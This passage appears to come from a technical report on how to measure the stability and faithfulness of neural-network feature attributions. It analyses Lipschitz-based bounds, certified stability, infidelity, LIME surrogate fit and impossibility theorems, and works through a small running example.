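The corresponding property of the network is *probabilistic Lipschitzness*. A network has it with constant L if its outputs satisfy the same kind of inequality for at least a share 1 - α of the nearby pairs:

P( |f(x) - f(x')| ≤ L‖x - x'‖ ) ≥ 1 - α, given ‖x - x'‖ ≤ r

Unlike an ordinary Lipschitz constant, this allows a few bad pairs, and anyone with data and access to the network can estimate it.

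Suppose the running example's inputs are spread evenly over the unit square and r is 0.1. About 6% of nearby pairs lie on opposite sides of the kink, and for these pairs the gradient's ratio is at least 14.1. In the remaining pairs, both points have the same gradient, so the gradient's astuteness is about 0.94 for every λ from 0 to 14. The Shapley attribution's astuteness reaches 1 at λ = 1.

### From the network's constant to SHAP's

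Khan and colleagues prove that if the network is L-Lipschitz with probability 1 - α, SHAP's astuteness is at least 1 - β when λ is 2 × d^(1/p) × L, where d is the number of features and p sets the distance measure (p = 2 gives ordinary straight-line distance). The theorem concerns exact Shapley values with a baseline of zero.

1. A feature's Shapley value is a weighted average, over subsets of the other features, of the output with the feature present minus the output with it zeroed. The weights sum to 1.
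2. Subtract this value for x' from the value for x. Each subset now contributes two differences between the inputs, one with the feature present and one with it zeroed.
3. Zeroing the same features in x and x' can't move them further apart. Each difference is therefore at most L times the original distance, and the feature's attribution changes by at most 2L times that distance.
4. If none of d entries exceeds some size, the length of the vector is at most d^(1/p) times that size. This gives the full bound.

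In the running example d is 2 and L is 1.41, so the bound is 2 × 1.41 × 1.41 = 4. The true constant on the unit square is only 1. The bound is higher because the proof allows for every output to change at the full rate. The Shapley value of x1 involves four outputs, but only the one with both inputs present changes, and it has a weight of one half. This gap can be much larger with more features. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with each colour value as a feature, the bound is 776 times L.

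The step from α to β is the weak point because estimating L from data gives α for pairs of real inputs, but SHAP runs the network on inputs with features zeroed, which may not resemble anything in the data. The paper's lemma assumes that the data distribution also covers these masked inputs. It shows only that β is at least α and that the two approach each other when points with zeros are very rare compared with points without them, so it gives no upper bound on β.

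The problem can be severe even for a single ReLU, such as max(0, 10 × x1 - 100 × x2) on data where both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. The output is zero for every input in this range, so the network passes at any L with α = 0. But masking x2 by setting it to zero raises the output to 10 × x1, which makes the Shapley attribution (5 × x1, -5 × x1). This attribution changes by 7.07 per unit change in x1, although the network's output is constant over the data. Anyone applying the theorem should therefore estimate L on masked pairs as well.

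Khan and colleagues give the same bound for explainers that remove one feature at a time, such as occlusion, and state that it needs no assumption about masked inputs. The network above is a counterexample, because its occlusion attribution, (0, -10 × x1), also changes while the output stays at zero. Their third theorem covers RISE, which scores a feature by the average output over random masks that keep it. The RISE bound is half as large, but they prove it only when every nearby pair satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

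| Explainer | Bound in the running example | True constant on the unit square |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 4 | 2 |
| RISE, each feature kept half the time | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient | none | infinite |

A loose bound can still show that an explainer is stable. If a user can tolerate a constant of 4, SHAP is stable enough on this network. The bound can't establish instability, since attributions may move far less than it allows, and it can't rank SHAP against occlusion, because the two share a bound but differ by a factor of two. If a measured ratio exceeds the bound, the fault must lie in the approximation of the Shapley values, such as too few sampled subsets, or in the estimate of L, because exact Shapley values can't exceed the bound if L also holds for masked inputs.

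### How the explainer removes features

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, avoid the problem with β by assuming that L holds for all possible inputs, masked ones included. They then extend the bound to other ways of removing a feature. An explainer can substitute a fixed baseline, or average over values drawn from the whole dataset (marginal removal), or average over values that plausibly accompany the features still present (conditional removal). The bound on the explainer's constant is a product of two factors:

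- For removal, the factor is L with a baseline or marginal removal, and L + 2BM with conditional removal.
- For combining the outputs, the factor is 2√d for SHAP and occlusion, and √d for RISE.

B is the largest possible size of the output, and M measures how quickly the plausible substitutes for missing features change as the remaining features change. The 2BM term is the instability that the explainer adds. Even if the network is smooth, a small change in x1 can change the substitutes for a missing x2, and therefore the attribution. M is zero when the features are independent. For two standardised Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.9 and a network that outputs probabilities, the paper's formula adds about 3.1 to L. At a correlation of 0.99 it adds about 10, and at 1 the bound is infinite. In a simulation with perfectly correlated features, the measured changes remained finite but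 were larger than with the other two kinds of removal.

The ranking reverses when the network changes and the input stays the same, as after retraining or compression. The attribution then changes by at most 2√d (or √d for RISE) times the largest difference between the two networks' outputs. With baseline or marginal removal, the largest difference is taken over all inputs, but with conditional removal, only over inputs that can occur in the data. Lin and colleagues built two logistic regressions, one with weights of 5 on x1 and 0 on x2, and the other with those weights swapped. They made x1 and x2 always equal, so the two models agree on all realistic data. Conditional SHAP gave the models nearly identical attributions, while baseline and marginal SHAP distinguished them. The stability of conditional SHAP is not always useful, since it would not show an auditor which of two duplicate features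 a model uses.

### Training smoother networks

All these bounds shrink as L does, so a smoother network should get steadier attributions. Khan and colleagues tested this by training a four-layer network with a strong, a weak or no constraint on each layer's Lipschitz constant. After each training step, they shrank any weight matrix that violated the constraint. For SHAP, RISE and CXPlain (which also scores features by removing them), astuteness reached 1 at a smaller λ when the constraint was strong.

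They also compared measured astuteness with the lower bound predicted from the network, for four kinds of classifier on seven datasets. Averaged over the values of λ, measured astuteness exceeded the bound in every case, by 0.003 to 0.761 overall and by 0.039 to 0.522 for the four-layer network. Where the gap is large, the bound has little predictive value. They set the radius r to the median distance between training points, so half of all training pairs counted as nearby. The results are therefore better evidence about broad similarity across a dataset than about barely changed inputs.

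Scale may explain part of the constraint's effect, because shrinking a network's output also shrinks L and every SHAP attribution. Lin and colleagues trained networks on wine-quality data and on MNIST with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower L. Shapley attributions changed less under noise as the penalty rose, and the same trend appeared when they compared attributions by correlation, which ignores scale. Accuracy barely fell on these datasets, but strong weight decay reduced it for a larger network on ImageNet photographs.

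Some networks are built to have a known Lipschitz constant. In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) used a loss from optimal transport to train networks whose output can't change faster than the input. They prove that, for an ideal solution with well-separated classes, the gradient points to the nearest input the network would classify differently, and the size of the output gives the distance to it. Plain gradients from these networks were less noisy than those from ordinary networks and scored about as well as SmoothGrad.

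A Lipschitz constant of 1 can't be the whole reason, because max(0, x - 1) has the same constant and its gradient still jumps at x = 1. The training loss is presumably much of the reason.

### Normalised astuteness

To compute astuteness, one must choose λ, and that choice can determine which explainer scores higher. On the unit square with r = 0.1, the gradient scores 0.94 and the Shapley attribution 0.67 at λ = 0.5, but at λ = 1 the gradient still scores 0.94 while the Shapley attribution scores 1.

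Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and the Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models*, propose *normalised astuteness*, which avoids the need to choose a single λ. For each explainer, they raise λ until astuteness reaches 1, divide the λ axis by that value, and report the area under the resulting curve. They argue that a good score should be bounded, independent of the other explainers in the comparison, a single number for the whole dataset, and simple to set up. The local Lipschitz estimate and average sensitivity have no upper limit and apply to one input at a time, so they fail two of these criteria.

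The comparison of the scores uses a two-layer network on XOR, a toy problem with two inputs. Its version of average sensitivity divides each change by the distance moved.

| Score on XOR | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised astuteness | 0.697 | 0.782 | higher |
| Mean local Lipschitz estimate | 1.195 | 0.041 | lower |
| Mean average sensitivity | 0.910 | 0.756 | lower |

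All three favour SHAP, but the figures are inconsistent. SHAP's average ratio is given as 0.756 and its largest ratio over the same neighbours as 0.041, but an average can't exceed the largest value. The paper's text also gives the normalised scores as 0.794 and 0.990. In a wider test on XOR, Iris and MNIST with networks of four depths, SHAP scored highest in eight of twelve cases and LIME in the other four.

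A more serious problem with the normalisation is that an explainer can raise its score by having a worse worst case. Each pair of inputs counts towards astuteness once λ passes that pair's ratio, so the area equals 1 − (mean ratio / largest ratio), which measures how far a typical pair falls below the worst pair. In the running example, the Shapley attribution scores about 0.68. The gradient's astuteness never reaches 1 at any finite λ, but in any large sample the closest pair across the kink sets a finite largest ratio, and the gradient then scores at least about 0.94. An explainer whose attributions always moved by exactly the distance between the inputs would score 0. Reporting the final λ beside the area would expose these cases.

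Simpson and colleagues also prove bounds for Integrated Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, but each bound has the smallest distance between any two inputs in its denominator. The SmoothGrad bound is 2L divided by that distance, so it would be about 2,800 if the closest two inputs in the running example were 0.001 apart.

Some explainers have no useful bound of this kind, however smooth the network is. Khan and colleagues give the example of LIME's option to sort tabular features into bins. Two inputs in the same bins get the same attribution, but two almost identical inputs on either side of a bin's edge can get completely different ones solely because of the explainer.

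### Certificates for selected features

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) use "stability" in a different sense in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*. They select a set of features, such as the top 25% by SHAP, and zero the rest. They call the selection stable if adding any further features leaves the predicted class unchanged. In their opening example, a network classifies the selected patches of a photograph as a goldfish, but adding one more patch changes the prediction to axolotl.

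An attribution can have a small Lipschitz constant even when the features it selects are unstable, in the sense that adding another feature reverses the network's decision. Suppose the network in the running example approves a loan when its output is above 0. At (0.6, 0.5), it rejects the loan when only x1 is selected and approves it when x2 is added, although the Shapley attribution has a Lipschitz constant of only 1.

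Large inputs have too many possible additions to check, so Xue and colleagues replace the network with a smoothed one. They randomly keep each feature with probability q, zero the others, and average the network's class probabilities over many such masks. A feature can affect the average only when a mask keeps it, so adding one feature changes any class probability by at most q. If the top class leads the runner-up by a margin m on the selected features, adding up to m / (2q) features cannot change the prediction. With a margin of 0.8 and q = 1/8, the limit is 3.2, so the prediction is safe against adding any three features.

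The margin can't exceed 1, so q must be at most one half to certify even a single addition. Smaller values of q certify more additions but zero more of the input, which lowers accuracy, more so for the ResNet50 image network than for transformers. The certificates also understated the smoothed network's stability, since attacks on it often had to add up to half the input before the prediction changed.

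Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, object that such a certificate covers the smoothed network and not the original. They estimate the share of possible additions of up to r features that leave the original network's prediction unchanged. About 150 random additions are enough to estimate this share to within 0.1 with 90% confidence. On image networks, selections by LIME and SHAP were more stable under such additions than those by gradient-based explainers, but on a language model the explainers were hard to tell apart. Sampling can miss rare failures. If 22 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, we can conclude with 90% confidence only that at most 10% of possible additions would change it. The paper calls a similar result a certificate of "hard" stability, which is a stronger property than the result proves.

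Smoothing can also certify an attribution against changes to the *input*, which is what stability means elsewhere in this report. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise to an image many times and record whether each pixel is in the top K% by attribution. If a pixel's status is the same in more than a fraction t of the noisy copies, its status in the smoothed map can't change within a certain radius of the original image. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and t = 0.75, the radius is 0.067. Other pixels get no certificate. The method needs no Lipschitz constant and works with any explainer, but it keeps only whether each pixel is in the top K%. Of twelve explainers tested on five ImageNet networks, RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the layers, offered the best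 balance of certified stability, localisation and fidelity. *Certified Circuits* (2026) applies a related method to circuits, the subsets of a network's components that carry out a task, and certifies that they survive small edits to the dataset used to find them.

### Whether an attribution should be steadier than the network

An explainer's Lipschitz constant can be compared with the network's only if the attributions and the output are on a common scale. On the unit square, SHAP attributes half the network's output to each input, and occlusion attributes all of it to each. Their Lipschitz constants are 1 and 2, and the network's is 1.41, even though both methods' attributions are exactly proportional to the output. SHAP's constant is lower than the network's because its attributions are smaller, not because it filters out any variation in the output.

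Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered an image classifier that relies on the object and, for some inputs, on background noise. They thought that whether an attribution should include the noise depends on its purpose. For debugging, the goal is to trace the output back to the input exactly, so the attribution should include the noisy pixels. For understanding both the network and the phenomenon it models, they argued that the attribution should include only the aspects that the network uses consistently for nearby inputs. It should then be at least as stable as the network, and perhaps more so.

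The other reason for wanting stability is that users can then apply an attribution to nearby inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) supports this by proving that a gradient becomes informative about a whole neighbourhood once a user knows how little it varies there. But this is a reason to *measure* the stability of the network's gradient. If an explainer produces the stability by averaging, the user learns only that the average is stable, and the network's own gradient may still change sharply.

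The case against extra stability is strongest in debugging. Suppose a network that reads chest X-rays relies on a hospital's printed marker, but only when the marker is brighter than some threshold. Near that threshold, the network's use of the marker is unstable, and an attribution that kept only the consistently used pixels could leave the marker out. A doctor studying the disease might prefer that attribution, but an engineer using it to decide whether to deploy the network would miss its reliance on the marker.

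## Measuring how well an attribution predicts the network's output

The engineer deciding whether to deploy the X-ray network needs an attribution that describes what the network does, whether or not the attribution is stable. One way to check this is to use the attribution to predict how the output will change. If it gives x1 a slope of 1, lowering x1 by 0.05 should lower the output by 0.05, and anyone who can run the network can test that prediction.

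### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues built a score on this idea in the same 2019 paper that introduced max-sensitivity, and Sarpong and Commey describe both scores as standard. *Infidelity* is the mean squared gap between the output change an attribution predicts and the change the network shows:

INFD = E[ ( I · φ - (f(x) - f(x - I)) )² ]

Here φ is the attribution, I is a perturbation (the amounts subtracted from each feature), and E is the average over the perturbation distribution. The procedure has four steps:

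1. Draw a perturbation I.
2. Multiply each feature's attribution by the amount subtracted from that feature, and add up the products. The total is the predicted drop in the output.
3. Run the network on x and on x - I. The difference is the actual drop.
4. Square the gap between the two drops, and average the squares over many draws.

Infidelity is 0 when the attribution perfectly predicts the change in the network's output. Unlike tests that delete the top-ranked features, infidelity doesn't use the attribution to choose perturbations. In the terms of *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), it uses the attribution only in the rule that assesses each comparison.

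In the running example, max(0, x1 + x2 - 1) at (0.6, 0.5), suppose each perturbation sets one of the two features, chosen with equal probability, to zero. Setting either one to zero lowers the output from 0.1 to 0. The gradient, (1, 1), predicts drops of 0.6 and 0.5, so its gaps are 0.5 and 0.4 and its infidelity is (0.25 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.205. This is about twenty times worse than the infidelity of an attribution of all zeros, which contains no information: it predicts no drop, so both gaps are 0.1 and its infidelity is 0.01.

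The formula takes attributions per unit of input. Contributions such as SHAP's or occlusion's must therefore first be divided by each feature's distance from its baseline, which here equals the feature's value. The Shapley attribution (0.05, 0.05) becomes (0.083, 0.1), which predicts a drop of 0.05 when either feature is removed and scores 0.0025. Occlusion's (0.1, 0.1) becomes (0.167, 0.2), which predicts both drops exactly and scores 0.

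Division fails for a feature already at its baseline, like the black pixels that fill most of an MNIST image. Yeh and colleagues avoided this by marking each removed feature with a 1 and every other feature with a 0, then multiplying these marks by the contributions directly. The two methods give the same score wherever both work.

They also multiplied each attribution by whichever constant gave it the lowest infidelity before scoring it. In the example, the best constant for the gradient is 0.18, which cuts its infidelity from 0.205 to 0.00008. The best constant for the Shapley attribution is 2, which lowers its infidelity to 0, the same as occlusion's. After rescaling, the score compares only the proportions between features, and no attribution can score worse than all zeros, because the constant can be zero. Rescaling can reverse the ranking, so readers need to know whether a paper rescaled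 before reporting infidelity.

Infidelity is measured in squared units of the network's output, so doubling the output quadruples the score. For gradient times input, Yeh and colleagues report 2.38 on MNIST, 15.99 on CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs) and 0.25 on ImageNet. The lowest score doesn't mean that the method works best on ImageNet. Dividing each score by that of the all-zero attribution on the same network would remove the units.

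### The attribution with the lowest infidelity

For a fixed perturbation distribution, finding the best attribution is a linear regression. The quantity to predict is the actual drop, Δ(I) = f(x) - f(x - I). The predictors are the entries of I, the coefficients are the attribution, and each perturbation has a weight equal to its probability. The regression has no intercept, because a perturbation of zero changes nothing. Setting the derivative of the infidelity to zero gives

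E[ I (I · φ - Δ(I)) ] = 0

and solving for φ gives

φ* = E[ I Iᵀ ]⁻¹ E[ I Δ(I) ]

where I Iᵀ is the matrix of products of every pair of entries in I. When perturbations remove one feature at a time, no two entries are ever non-zero together, so each feature can be solved separately. For x1 in the example, the matrix entry is ½ × 0.6² = 0.18 and the right-hand side is ½ × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.03. The best attribution for x1 is therefore 0.03 / 0.18 = 0.167, which is occlusion's answer.

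Yeh and colleagues also write the same solution in terms of gradients. The actual drop equals I multiplied by the average gradient on the straight line from x - I to x, which is the average that Integrated Gradients computes. The best attribution is therefore a weighted average of these average gradients over many perturbations, and they liken it to SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients.

The matrix inverse in the formula exists only if the perturbations vary in as many directions as there are features. For images, this takes many runs of the network. Yeh and colleagues used 20,000 perturbations, merged ImageNet pixels into blocks of four, and added a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix when the matrix had no inverse.

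Even the best attribution may have an infidelity above zero, because it gives each feature a single number and the network may not be linear over the perturbations. Suppose the perturbation removes x1, x2 or both, with probability one third each. All three removals lower the output by 0.1, but the forecast for removing both has to be the sum of the other two forecasts. The best attribution gives each feature a contribution of 0.067. Each forecast is then wrong by 0.033, so the infidelity is 0.0011.

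### How the choice of perturbation decides the ranking

Several well-known explainers turn out to be the best possible attribution for some perturbation distribution. Yeh and colleagues prove four cases:

- If the perturbation nudges one feature by a vanishingly small amount, the gradient is optimal.
- If it sets one feature at a time to zero, occlusion is optimal.
- If it always moves every feature to the baseline at once, any complete attribution is optimal.
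- If it sets random subsets of features to zero with SHAP's weights, the Shapley value is optimal.

The third case is very permissive because a single perturbation gives the regression only one equation, which has many solutions. In the example, the contributions (5, -4.9) sum to the right total of 0.1, so they score a perfect 0 for removing both features together but 24.5 for removing one at a time.

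In the fourth case, a subset of k out of d features has a weight proportional to (d - 1) / (C × k × (d - k)), where C is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite when k = d, which in practice forces the contributions to sum to the total drop. In the example, removing either feature alone causes a drop of 0.1, and so does removing both. The contributions must therefore sum to 0.1 while each stays as close as possible to 0.1, which gives (0.05, 0.05).

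| Infidelity at (0.6, 0.5), without rescaling | Nudge one feature by 0.05 | Remove one feature | Remove both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.205 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 0.0017 | 0 | 0.01 |
| SHAP | 0.0021 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0021 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| All zeros | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The gradient scores perfectly in one column and ranks last in the other two. Mixing the perturbations also changes the order. If some remove both features and the rest remove one, occlusion beats SHAP when fewer than 20% remove both and loses to it when more than 20% do. The ranking depends on the perturbation distribution, so "explainer A has lower infidelity than explainer B" means little unless the reader knows how the evaluator perturbed the input.

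Yeh and colleagues argue that removing scattered pixels from a photograph destroys little information, because the surrounding pixels remain. They therefore removed squares, 10 to 30 pixels wide on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the attribution optimised for square removal had an infidelity of 2.27, compared with 5.78 for SHAP and about 16 for both Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. They acknowledge that this attribution was certain to score best, because they had optimised it for the same test. When they drew the perturbations with SHAP's weights, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

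Recent papers choose very different perturbations. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, uses 50 draws of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. This tests only faint noise across the whole image, so a good score is weak evidence that the attribution predicts how the output would change if a lesion or a printed marker disappeared. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) notes that any perturbation distribution biases the evaluation, and interprets its faithfulness scores as valid only under its own protocol. The same caution seems right for every infidelity score.

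### Explainers as local approximations

Yeh and colleagues' four cases fit the general pattern Han and colleagues describe, in which explainers approximate the network near one input. The seven explainers from the running example and C-LIME, a version of LIME that uses Gaussian noise, each fit a linear function near the input. They differ in the *neighbourhood* (the altered copies of the input they use) and the *loss* (the gap they minimise).

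| Explainer | Altered copies of the input | Squared gap in |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added | output |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | gradient |
| Gradient | Gaussian noise added, shrinking to nothing | gradient |
| Integrated Gradients | whole input multiplied by a random factor from 0 to 1 | gradient |
| Gradient times input | whole input multiplied by a factor close to 1 | gradient |
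| LIME | random subsets switched off, weighted towards the original | output |
| SHAP | random subsets switched off, with Shapley weights | output |
| Occlusion | one feature switched off | change in output |

SmoothGrad averages the network's gradients over noisy copies of the input. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, and this average is the gradient with the smallest mean squared distance to the network's gradients at those copies. C-LIME uses only the network's outputs, but it converges to the same answer as the number of copies grows. Minimising infidelity under Gaussian noise is the same regression as C-LIME's, so SmoothGrad is the best possible attribution by that measure. The test in *FRInGe* therefore favours SmoothGrad with noise of 0.02 over every other explainer, whatever the network.

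Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Take the linear function whose worst error over all possible inputs is smallest, and call that error the distance between the network and linear functions. The theorem says that however well an attribution's linear function fits in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least that distance. The proof is short:

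1. Search all possible inputs for the one where the attribution's linear function is most wrong.
2. Define a new neighbourhood as the straight line from the original input to that worst input.
3. The worst error on this line is the function's worst error anywhere, which can't be smaller than that of the best linear function.

On the unit square, the best linear approximation to the running example is (x1 + x2) / 2 - 0.25, whose error never exceeds 0.25. The gradient's linear function is x1 + x2 - 1. It is exact wherever the output is positive, but at (0, 0) it gives -1, while the output is 0. Its worst error on the line from (0.6, 0.5) to (0, 0) is therefore 1, above the 0.25 guaranteed for the best approximation.

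The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It establishes only that there is some neighbourhood where the attribution predicts the network's output badly, and the proof constructs that neighbourhood to include the worst input anywhere, which may be nothing like the inputs a user cares about. This is a good reason to state the neighbourhood, but it doesn't show that attributions are unreliable close to the input.

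In an experiment in the same paper, Han and colleagues explained predictions from networks trained on World Health Organization life-expectancy data, altered the features that each explainer ranked lowest, and measured how much the output changed, with less change being better. Each explainer did best on the kind of perturbation built into it: LIME, SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input when they set those features to zero, and SmoothGrad and the gradient when they added Gaussian noise instead.

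Han and colleagues propose choosing an explainer by a rule called *model recovery*, which requires the explainer to return the network's weights if the network is linear. For continuous data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass, while the other five explainers return each weight multiplied by its input. For binary data, only LIME, SHAP and occlusion pass. For features with several discrete values, none of the eight passes, so Han and colleagues recommend designing a new explainer.

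Which explainers pass the rule on continuous data depends largely on the difference in units between rates and contributions, and Han and colleagues note that a small change to the loss would let Integrated Gradients pass. Their argument against switching features on and off is stronger. Suppose the network computes sin(πx) and the input is 1. The output is zero whether the feature is on or off, so occlusion, LIME and SHAP all return zero, although the output rises to 1 in between. Among the explainers that pass, the user still has to choose a neighbourhood, and the rule provides no criterion for that choice.

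### How well LIME's own model fits

LIME comes with a fidelity score of its own, because it fits an explicit model (a *surrogate*) whose predictions anyone can compare with the network's. As *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) writes it, LIME minimises a weighted sum of squared gaps between the two, where a copy at distance D from the input has weight exp(-D² / σ²). The *bandwidth* σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The usual measure of fit is the weighted R²:

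R² = 1 - (weighted squared gaps between surrogate and network) / (weighted squared gaps between the network's outputs and their mean)

An R² of 1 means the surrogate fits perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than a constant. Because of the division, R² has no units and can be compared between networks, unlike raw infidelity.

*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) uses R² in a typical way. For each prediction made by its models of energy systems, it fits LIME to 5,000 altered copies of the input. It then averages R² over the test cases and treats a high value as evidence that the coefficients represent the model's local behaviour.

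The running example shows how this can go wrong. With equal weights on LIME's four copies, R² is 0.67. As the weight on the copy with both features off shrinks to zero, the coefficients double to (0.1, 0.1) and R² rises to 1. R² improves only because the fit ignores the copy that the surrogate can't match, where the surrogate now predicts -0.1 and the true output is 0.

Overfitting has a similar effect. A linear model with as many coefficients as copies can usually match every output, whatever the network does. Han and colleagues observe that LIME implementations don't set aside copies for testing, although this is routine elsewhere in machine learning. *Geo-SMILE* (2026), an explainer for geographic models, tests its surrogates on held-out copies. Those for property-level features reach a weighted R² of 0.91 in Hull, 0.99 in Seattle and 0.94 in Chicago, and those for location reach 0.91,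 0.84 and 0.84 in the same order.

The bandwidth can change both the fit and the attribution. *s-LIME* (2022) varied it on a dataset of wines and found that the surrogate explained at most 60% of the variation in the model's output. At a bandwidth of 0.1, all the surrogate's coefficients were zero. *s-LIME* found no stated reason for LIME's default of 0.75 for tabular data.

A surrogate can also fit better far from the input than close to it. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) measured LIME's fit within circles of increasing radius on a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons. The fit was significantly worse in small circles than in large ones, because the classifier's overall shape influenced the surrogate more than the nearby boundary did. A single R² over all the copies would not show this difference.

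A surrogate's prediction can be far from the model's output even at the input being explained. White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, recorded the surrogate's predictions in a LIME tutorial that explains a random forest trained on iris flowers. In about 20% of explanations, the surrogate's prediction differed from the forest's probability by more than 0.4. LIME shows users the surrogate's coefficients but not its predictions, so people following the tutorial would not have seen these errors.

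White and d'Avila Garcez prefer to measure fidelity at the decision boundary. They change one feature until the classifier's decision flips, calculate where the surrogate predicts the flip, and report the distance between the two points. Their explainer, CLEAR, forces its regression to pass through the input and fits it to about 200 points chosen between the input and the boundary. By this measure, CLEAR was over 40% more faithful than LIME on average across five datasets, but only CLEAR was designed with this measure in mind.

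Another weakness is that the copies are synthetic, so the fit can describe behaviour that no real input would trigger. The earlier network max(0, 10 × x1 - 100 × x2) outputs zero for every real input and a positive number only when x2 is switched off. On this network, LIME with equal weights gives x2 a large negative attribution and has an R² of 0.67, the same as in the running example.

R² can also be high when the surrogate misses what makes the network more accurate than a simple model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to whole regression networks. Some matched the network closely but lost this advantage, and in several cases they predicted the data worse than a linear model trained on the data directly. An R² of 0.95 leaves 5% of the variation in the network's output unexplained, and that 5% may be what makes the network more accurate.

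### A test with people

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether attributions with lower infidelity help people. They made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained two networks. In the first network's training data, the image always agreed with the caption, and the network learned to rely on the image. For the second, they replaced 60% of the images at random, and the network learned to rely on the caption. They confirmed this by testing the networks with half of the input missing. The second network was 98% accurate with only the caption and no better than chance with only the image.

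Sixteen people then looked at attributions and said which half the network was using. Each person did one task for every combination of network and explainer, which gave 32 answers per explainer.

| Explainer | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Attribution with the lowest infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

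The rows fall in the same order by score as by number of correct answers, but the first three have 15, 16 and 17 correct out of 32, none of which is distinguishable from guessing. Only the last row is clearly different from the others.

That difference arose because the perturbation used to define infidelity removed either the left or the right half of the picture, and the correct answer was always one of those halves. The best attribution therefore came from the measurements that settle the question, while the other explainers were given no information about which regions mattered. Yeh and colleagues suggest that in general a caption detector could supply the regions, but this would still require knowing to check the captions. The study is good evidence for matching the perturbation to the user's question, but it doesn't show that low infidelity helps people who don't already suspect a particular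 feature.

### What complete attributions cannot reveal

Measuring infidelity requires running the network again, but people who receive an attribution often have only the numbers. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for some explainers, people can infer very little from the numbers alone about how the network behaves near the input.

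The theorem applies to explainers that are complete and linear. *Linear* here means that if a network is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

Two small networks show the problem. Both ignore x2:

A = max(0, x1 - 0.5)

B = min(0.4 × x1, 0.7 - x1)

A and B both output 0.1 at x1 = 0.6 and 0 at a baseline of zero, so Integrated Gradients and SHAP give x1 an attribution of 0.1 for both. But a small increase in x1 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. If a loan applicant took the positive attribution to mean that increasing x1 would help, they would be right only about A.

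Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this. For any behaviour near the input and any number, they construct a network that has that behaviour and for which the feature's attribution equals that number. The network depends on only one feature, so completeness and linearity force the attribution to equal the output at the input minus the average output at the baseline. The chosen behaviour fixes the output at the input. The baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of the input, so they can adjust the function outside that neighbourhood to make the difference equal the chosen number.

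Suppose a user has some rule for deciding from the attribution whether the output rises or falls with a feature. By the theorem, the rule's worst success rate on networks where the output rises and its worst on networks where the output falls sum to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The same holds for deciding whether the network responds to a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite clinical trial research in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival, an inference that can fail in the same way.

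The gradient doesn't have this problem for small enough changes, because it doesn't depend on the baseline and has opposite signs for A and B. This isn't guaranteed for larger changes, and how small the changes must be depends on the network.

A worst-case theorem might not matter if training never produced networks like B, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested explainers on trained networks. They used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each, and changed features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no explainer beat guessing by much on images. The image result is weaker evidence against the explainers because the task was to predict the effect of changing one pixel, and people usually look at regions.

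A defender of SHAP can reply that it was never meant to predict small changes. It divides the difference between the output and the baseline output among the features, and an attribution of 0.1 is correct for both A and B. I think this reply defends the mathematics, but it does not justify using the attributions to advise applicants on what to change, which is a common use.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows how little a user can infer from an explainer's output. Sarpong and Commey's survey misreads it as showing that no explainer can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both of the theorem's requirements. The survey's summary better fits *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear. That proof starts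 from equally good models that rank the features differently, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not require the features to be correlated.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extend the doubts to the gradient. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the set of networks that could have produced the prediction to a set with less capacity to fit random labels. For a linear function, the output and gradient at one point determine the whole function. But if the function may also have tiny, steep wiggles, the gradient may reflect only a wiggle and is no longer informative. SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for trees in general. They conclude that developers who supply attributions should also disclose how simple or smooth the model is.

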